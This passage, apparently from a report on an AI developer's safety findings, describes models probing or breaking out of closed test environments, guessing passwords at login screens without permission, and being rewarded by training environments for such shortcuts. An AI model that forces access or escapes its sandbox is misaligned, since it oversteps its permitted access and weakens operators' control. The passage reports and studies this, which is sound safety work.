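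Training for the released version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, a difference that may have mattered. The penalty makes an assistant less tiresome, but it could also discourage an agent from asking its operator whether a system is real. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Training on puzzles in BeliefTrack improved belief revision on a puzzle the model had not practised, so this kind of training can carry over. It is less clear how far a habit of stopping at obstacles carries over. In simulated coding tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But when Anthropic gave its models a login screen and no password, all of them, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess one in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds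 in about 20% of runs.

Training had taught the models to do this. Some of the computer tasks began at a login screen, supplied no valid password, and rewarded models that got in anyway. Anthropic audited these environments and found that about half rewarded such shortcuts or left them open. It has removed those environments until it can fix them, and has added tasks that discourage the behaviour. It also says that its main behavioural audit may still not test some situations enough, including impossible tasks.
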